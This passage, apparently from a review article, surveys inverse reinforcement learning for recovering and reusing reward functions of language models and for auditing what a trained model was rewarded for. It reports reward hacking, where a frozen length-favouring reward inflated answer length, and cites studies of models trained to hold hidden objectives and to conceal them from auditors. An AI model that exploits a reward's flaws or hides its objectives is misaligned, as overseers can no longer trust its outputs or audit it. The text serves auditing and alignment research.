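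The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the demonstrations, then trained it further on the learned reward. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the result to the original model, ignoring ties. Fine-tuning alone scored 79.0%.

| Learned reward | Length included | Length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

When the reward included length as a feature, training on the frozen reward made the model worse than it had been after fine-tuning. Its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, demonstrations scored higher than the model's answers in only about 8% of comparisons. The classifier's weights on length and length squared were both positive, so its score tended to keep rising as answers grew longer.

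Refitting the reward corrected this, but a developer cannot safely reuse a reward elsewhere if it needs constant correction. The frozen reward worked once length was left out, but a developer would have to know in advance which feature the model would exploit.

Wiliński and colleagues also applied their procedure to a second model family and a second dataset, with mostly positive results. They fitted a new reward each time, so these tests show that the procedure works in more than one setting, but they do not show whether a learned reward transfers between settings.

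### Reusing a reward on new problems

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full retraining test. They learned a reward for individual reasoning steps from solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then froze it and used it to train a fresh copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on another set of maths problems. The new model did about as well as one rewarded for correct final answers.

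This is good evidence that a learned reward can work on new prompts of a familiar kind. However, while learning the reward, Wu and colleagues also checked the model's own answers and treated the correct ones as additional expert examples, so the reward did not come from demonstrations alone. The reward model and the new policy also started from the same base model, so they may have shared weaknesses.

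Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried rewards across both tasks and models. They learned rewards from worked answers in school maths, general science and medicine, using two base models. They then had a third model write 16 answers to each question and used each reward to choose one. All 18 combinations of reward and task beat a random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. (In four cases, rewards from two different datasets gave exactly the same improvement, so some of the figures may be copying errors.)

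Choosing among 16 answers is a much less demanding test of a reward than training on it, because training can push the model towards whatever the reward overrates. In one experiment by Fanconi and colleagues, a model trained with a reward for every token solved only 38.4% of the school maths problems, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Using the same reward to choose among the model's answers raised its score to 55.7%. A reward can therefore be useful for picking answers even when training on it works badly. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

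Other results provide less evidence about the reward itself. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model together with a critic that compares the model's answers with an expert's. Good performance from that model doesn't show whether the final critic could be used to train another model.

### Inferring what a trained model was rewarded for

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model stands in for human judgements. An investigator who has the trained language model but not the reward model can try to infer the reward from the language model's replies.

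In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested IRL on language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both models against a toxicity classifier, so they knew the true reward. Their IRL method then adjusted only a final linear layer to score non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the model before that training. On 500 withheld sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred rewards classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

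These figures are weak evidence that IRL can discover an unknown objective, because the researchers had already separated the examples by toxicity. The inferred rewards also classified the sentences slightly more accurately than the true reward did, so they must have disagreed with it on some sentences.

The reward was ambiguous even within a single training run. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward, one after each pass through the data. Eight of them classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others mainly gave high scores to harmless ones. All the versions came from one model trained on one classifier, so their differences show what the data did not determine. They do not show what different people want, though the researchers regard the variety as a strength because it may reflect a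 range of human preferences.

They also trained new policies on the inferred rewards. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on a separate set of prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging, but the result for the larger one is nearly uninformative because even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour.

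### Measuring uncertainty about the reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They used models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and again assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of fixed text features. If Δφ is the difference in features between a trained model's reply and an untrained model's reply to the same prompt, the probability of preferring the former is

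P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · Δφ))

Here θ holds the unknown weights and α is a fixed scale. The method updated its distribution over θ in five rounds, each with new data.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. Accuracy would not have predicted this difference, since the reward inferred in a single round ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly and the reward inferred in five rounds ranked 75.2%.

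The distribution over rewards narrowed a great deal between the first round and the last, which Bou and colleagues interpret as reduced ambiguity. But a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, more data will narrow the distribution around a wrong reward.

The uncertainty measure was good at detecting text with irrelevant keywords inserted, and it had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. That correlation is largely a result of the reward's mathematical form, because the variance of a weighted sum of features increases as the features move away from their average. An investigator can therefore use the measure to identify unfamiliar text, but not to find mistakes that the reward makes on familiar text.

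### Reconstructing five known rewards

The strongest test of recovery so far is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, with five different reward models and tried to reconstruct each one. Their method assumes that RLHF changes the probability of a reply y to a prompt x as follows:

π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the model before RLHF, π_E is the model after it, β controls how far training may move the model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If training makes a polite reply three times as likely and a rude one a third as likely, the polite reply's reward must be higher by β log 9, or about 2.2β. The reward is then known except for a constant for each prompt.

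In practice, nobody can measure the probability of every reply, so Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the one reply from the trained model among four from the untrained model. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained the original model again on each reconstructed reward. The table compares the average true reward with the results of other approaches.

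| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 |
| Supervised imitation of the trained model | 3.78 |
| Reconstructed reward | 4.41 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 |
| Original reward | 4.55 |

Training on the reconstructed reward produced 94% of the original improvement, compared with 68% for supervised imitation. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same contrast between replies without producing a separate reward, did slightly better than both, so the reconstructed reward is useful mainly because an investigator can inspect it.

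The formula also limits what an inspection can find, because it captures only what RLHF changed. If the original model already flattered its users and RLHF did not change that, the reconstructed reward would assign no value to flattery, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model had no tendency to flatter.

### From one objective to many

Toxicity is an unusually easy objective to recover, because a few words often reveal it. Bou and colleagues also tested helpfulness. The inferred reward ranked 72.5% of helpfulness pairs correctly for a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On toxicity, the same increase in size raised accuracy from 75.2% to 77.3%. Recovery was therefore no harder for the larger models, but the gains were too small to support a forecast for models many times larger.

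Having several objectives creates a different problem, because the data may not show how much weight each one has. Suppose RLHF rewards both accuracy and politeness, and nearly every reply that improves on one also improves on the other by the same amount. Weights of 1 and 1 then fit the data as well as weights of 2 and 0. The investigator can tell these weightings apart only with prompts where an accurate reply has to be blunt. With ten objectives there are 45 pairs that might conflict, and ordinary prompts may include few examples of some conflicts.

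Beigi and colleagues' results may reflect this difficulty. Their lowest correlation, 0.81, was for ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several objectives. But the five reward models also differed in other ways, so this one case can't establish the cause.

Developers may also train a large model in several stages, with different rewards for conversation, coding and safety, so a single reward may not explain the model's behavior. Success with small models trained on one known reward makes it plausible that IRL can detect a strong, common influence on a larger model's replies, but gives little reason to trust that IRL would recover all of that model's objectives.

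### Tests that are still missing

An investigator should withhold whole types of prompt from the method. For example, the method could infer a reward from casual conversations, and the investigator could then compare it with the true reward on medical questions and programming tasks. The comparison should include the replies with the highest inferred reward.

The investigator should also train a model from a different family on the frozen reward, because it would write differently and might exploit different errors. Joselowitz, Bou, Beigi and their colleagues all retrained the kind of model from which they had inferred the reward. The test should include the usual controls, here the true reward and a deliberately poor one, such as a reward based only on length.

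The most direct test of inspection is to plant an objective and see whether the method finds it. Researchers have already built suitable models to test auditing methods other than IRL. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates such methods on models with hidden behaviours. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand, and found internal features that identified them. *Diff Mining* (2026) examined a model trained to act on 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide this. It compared the model's token probabilities with another model's and found words, such as "chocolate", that pointed to some of the beliefs.

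In an IRL version, one team would plant the objective and another would receive only the models before and after training. The second team would have to describe the objective and predict which new prompts would trigger it. Some of the models should have no planted objective, so that the test also measures false alarms. Beigi and colleagues' method would need changes to pass, because its diagnosis step requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour.

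The planted objective should also be rare. If it affects one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 50,000 prompts will contain about 50 relevant cases, and a sample of 5,000 only about five. As with trips over a closed bridge, missing the objective would barely change overall accuracy, so the first team should score its detection separately.
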